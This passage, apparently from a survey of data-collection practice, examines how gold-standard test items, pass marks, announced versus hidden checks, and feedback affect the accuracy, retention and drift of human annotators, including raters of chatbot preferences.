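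| Pass mark | Average score, own score visible | Average score, own score hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 95.2% | 94.2% |
| 70% | 93.6% | 93.3% |

Neither the pass mark nor showing the score made a statistically significant difference. People who knew that 70% was enough still scored about 94%, which appears to contradict the prediction by Liu and colleagues that raters will do only enough to meet a lenient pass mark. But the gold items were deliberately obvious, so raters could save little effort by getting them wrong. Scores were also near the maximum, so a real change in effort on harder items could go unnoticed.

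The strict pass mark did affect who stayed. Of the 267 people who faced it and could see their score, 200 stopped working once they fell below 96%. Many of them were probably good workers. A score of 96% allowed only one mistake in 30, so someone with a true accuracy of 95% would be below the mark about 45% of the time. (The researchers softened the rule by accepting any task in which all three gold items were right.)

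### Announced gold items for labelling faces

Accuracy did fall in Hettiachchi and colleagues' experiments on announced gold items. Workers drew a box around every face in a photo, which had one to 14 faces. The researchers used 140 photos, ten for each number of faces, and paid about four cents a face. They scored each box by dividing the area it shared with the correct box by the total area the two covered. A box 100 pixels square placed ten pixels too far right scores 82%, and a missed face scores zero. A photo with nine such boxes and one missed face would average 74%, almost exactly the average for workers who received no gold items.

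Everyone invited had already qualified for this kind of work under Amazon's own quality system. The researchers divided the pool of more than 8,000 people into separate groups for the conditions. People could label as few or as many photos as they liked. The paper reports 24 raters for the condition without gold items but gives no count for the others.

Raters learned that a photo was a test only after they had finished it. A feedback screen then showed their boxes beside the correct ones, with a score for each face and a count of any missed faces.

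| Announced gold items | Consequence of the score | Average box score | Quality as work went on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 73.7% | Fell |
| A fixed number at the start | Warning | 75.5% | Fell |
| One photo in five | Warning | 75.5% | Steady |
| Frequent at first, later one in 20 | Warning | 75.7% | Steady |
| One photo in five | Bonus | 74.7% | Not discussed |
| Frequent at first, with extra tests after a failure | Bonus, blocking and a running score | 79.3% | Not discussed |

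The first two rows are the best evidence against relying on a single test. Raters who had qualified earlier got worse without further testing, and so did those who received feedback only at the start.

Hettiachchi and colleagues conclude that testing at the start and regularly afterwards sustained quality significantly better than either alone. Their results support this conclusion for the comparison with testing only at the start, but hardly for the comparison with regular testing alone, which also kept quality steady and had an average score only 0.2 points lower. The practical advantage of the combined schedule was that it used fewer gold items, 11 over 100 photos compared with 20 for regular testing.

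The decline may instead reflect a change in who was doing the labelling. The researchers sorted the work into three stages by order of completion, and the last stage may contain mostly the people who labelled the most photos. If those people had been hasty from the start, average quality would fall without anyone getting worse. The type of work may explain why this result conflicts with the earlier study. A rater can save time by skipping small faces in a photo with many, while a yes-or-no question about one part of a picture offers little to skip.

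The size of the gains is also uncertain, because the statistical tests treated every labelled photo as independent evidence. If raters' averages varied with a standard deviation of ten points, two groups of 24 would typically differ by two or three points by chance. The gain of about two points from the simpler schedules is therefore weak evidence that they work. The 5.6-point gain in the last row is harder to explain by chance.

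### Why announced tests can help

Feedback can improve a rater's work by teaching the standard. A rater who has been drawing boxes around the whole head learns that the developer wants only the face, and can apply that to every later photo. Hidden gold items would reveal the same mistake repeatedly without correcting it. Raters can also object when an announced answer is wrong, and such objections might have exposed the mistaken claim about moss in the test by Li and colleagues.

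The consequences of a score can also make raters work harder, but the experiments don't separate this effect from that of feedback, because no group received feedback alone. Every group that received announced gold items also had a warning or a bonus. The warning said that poor work could cost raters future tasks, though the researchers blocked nobody in those conditions. The bonus was worth half the ordinary pay for a photo. Results did not differ significantly between the bonus and the warning (p = 0.26).

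The highest average, 79.3%, came from several changes combined. Raters could earn bonuses at different levels and always saw their running score. Anyone who failed a gold item immediately received another, and the researchers blocked raters who failed three in a row and whose overall average was too low. Blocking could account for much of the gain. Suppose raters who average 40% label a tenth of the photos, and the other raters average 79.6%. The overall score is then about 75.6%. If the other raters label those photos instead, it rises to 79.6%, even if nobody learns anything or tries harder.

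The improvement was largest on photos with the most faces, where extra effort matters most, which suggests that raters changed their behaviour. But raters in the best condition spent an average of 168 seconds on a photo, compared with 183 seconds for those without gold items. This fits better with raters having learned the standard than with their having taken more care, although the times are only a rough guide because they include any breaks.

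Many raters also left after a few photos when the gold items were announced. The researchers consider this a good result, since some people appear to have left because of the checks. The strict pass mark in the earlier experiment also drove people away, but the accuracy of those who continued did not change significantly. A developer who sees scores rise after introducing announced tests should therefore check whether the same people are doing the work.

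### Behaviour when no test is expected

A score on an announced test, like a qualification score, can't measure how raters behave when they don't expect a test. Announcing the test only after the rater has answered avoids that problem for that item, but raters still learn that more tests are likely, which partly determines how carefully they rate the next photo.

In the face-labelling experiments, the researchers had correct boxes for all 140 photos, so they could score ordinary work as well as gold items. Developers usually can't do this, because they have correct answers only for their gold items, perhaps a few hundred alongside a million unmarked comparisons. Hidden gold items measure everyday behaviour more closely than announced ones, at least until raters recognise them. Raters learn to recognise announced items faster because feedback identifies them, and Hettiachchi and colleagues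 warn that workers can use browser plug-ins to alert one another.

A developer could use announced items to teach raters and hidden ones to measure their work. The hidden items would have to be new to the raters. To see whether good habits last, the developer could stop the announced tests for some randomly chosen raters and compare their scores on the hidden items with everyone else's. None of these experiments did this.

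### Teaching raters instead of rejecting them

A test without feedback can reject people who needed only a short explanation. Suppose 100 candidates take a test of 20 items, each with two possible answers, and the pass mark is 17. Sixty of them judge correctly 95% of the time. Another 25 have misread a rule and get 70% right, but would reach 95% if someone explained it. The other 15 guess. About 62 people pass, and 22 of the 25 who could have learned fail. If the developer explained the rule and gave a second test on new items, it would have about 84 good raters.

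Vallurupalli, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *POQue*, chose not to write a qualification test because they thought an early misunderstanding could exclude capable workers who would benefit from feedback. Their workers on Mechanical Turk read short news reports and everyday stories, then described how each story ended, what led to the ending and how it changed the people involved. The researchers still required workers to have 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 98%.

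The researchers read each worker's first 10 to 30 answers, sent comments and paid a bonus for the time spent on the exchange. They kept the work of 163 people and removed the work of 26 others. Ten of the 26 had made no honest attempt, and the other 16 had tried but still didn't follow the instructions after repeated feedback.

The project shows that feedback can replace a qualification test, but without a comparison group that took a test, it can't show which works better. Vallurupalli and colleagues report that some workers improved but don't say how many or by how much. Other workers later reviewed 1,545 of the answers, and 77% received at least a neutral average mark on every part.

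Feedback of this kind also takes a lot of work. If each of the 163 workers wrote at least ten answers, the researchers had to read more than 1,600 closely, about a fifth of the dataset. The work might be too much for a project with thousands of raters, such as Community Alignment, which removed people who failed its checks. A developer could reduce it by sending comments only to people who narrowly fail a test, and not to those who clearly pass or were evidently guessing.

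### Feedback and drift in recent work

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have randomly assigned raters of chatbot replies to one test, regular tests or announced tests. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study. For about a year, two groups of annotators talked with a chatbot that answered from a set of documents, and they corrected its answers. One group worked for IBM, like the researchers, who gave it feedback directly. The other worked for an outside service, and all comments passed through an intermediary.

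The group with direct feedback produced better conversations, but fewer of them and with less variety. Feedback may have raised quality by giving everyone the same idea of a good conversation, which would also explain the lower variety. But IBM paid its own group by the hour and the outside group by the task. People paid by the hour have less reason to rush, so the payment method could explain some of the difference in quality and quantity.

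Other recent papers look for signs that raters' standards change over time (drift) or that raters are tiring. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) timed people as they compared 60 pairs of AI-written stories. The quickest median time was 108 seconds to read about 1,000 words of fiction and rate six qualities. The researchers kept one unusually fast rater's data, partly because that person, a professional reader, had worked at a steady pace. A steady pace is some evidence against growing fatigue, but it doesn't rule out skimming throughout.

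Repeated items can reveal drift even when there is no correct answer. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people marked annoying phrasing in research papers, and each saw 80 hidden repeats. One gave the same label on 61 of these and the other on 67. One person's rate of "annoying" labels for items from 2026 papers rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, so checking for fatigue during a single session would have missed the change.

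Drift can also show up as falling agreement. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) cites a project on three Nigerian languages in which raters' agreement on the sentiment of texts fell visibly from batch to batch. The project's researchers didn't investigate the cause. The raters may have become careless, or later batches may have been harder.

### From boxes to preferences

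The face-labelling results probably apply best to long chatbot replies with verifiable errors. Finding one wrong date in a page of text is like finding a small face in a crowd, since both require a search that a tired rater can end early. Regular announced tests might well keep raters searching. Feedback on the paracetamol item could also teach them to check whether two medicines share an ingredient, much as feedback on a missed face teaches someone to look in the background.

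Raters learn less from a single comparison than from a photo. A photo of ten people gives the rater ten scores and shows exactly where each box was wrong, while after a comparison the rater learns only whether the answer was right, unless someone writes an explanation. The mix of gold items also matters. If nine out of ten practice checks contain something harmful, raters may learn that "harmful" is usually the answer. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite an experiment on judging the relevance of search results in which an even mix of answers worked best.

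People may also be more consistent at placing boundaries than at interpreting what is inside them. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, reports that an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments twice, months apart, put the boundaries in much the same places but labeled the segments differently. The study covers only one reader and an unusual kind of text, but it is a reason to doubt that raters who draw boxes consistently also make consistent judgments.

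People can learn to express preferences by a set standard. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had people compare short drives by a simulated vehicle that lost a point for each move and gained points for collecting coins and reaching a goal. The researchers trained some people to prefer the drive that earned more points and others to prefer the one with better decisions, whatever it had earned so far. Both groups came close to following their rule, but in a new setting, those taught one of the rules no longer followed it. The researchers suggest that the combined training and transfer may have been too tiring. A chatbot rater who has learned from feedback on recipes might likewise fail to apply the lesson to legal advice.

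Preferences are also easier than boxes to change without the rater noticing. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), raters did not notice that researchers had swapped their recorded preferences. A rater who is told that reply B was better may therefore accept the verdict without understanding it, whereas someone who missed a face can see it in the photo.

On contested items, feedback can teach raters which answer the developer wants without making that answer correct. A rater who repeatedly sees "incorrect" after calling the joke about party supporters harmless will probably start calling such jokes demeaning. That is useful if the developer wants its policy applied consistently, but it spoils the data if the aim is to learn what people think of the joke.
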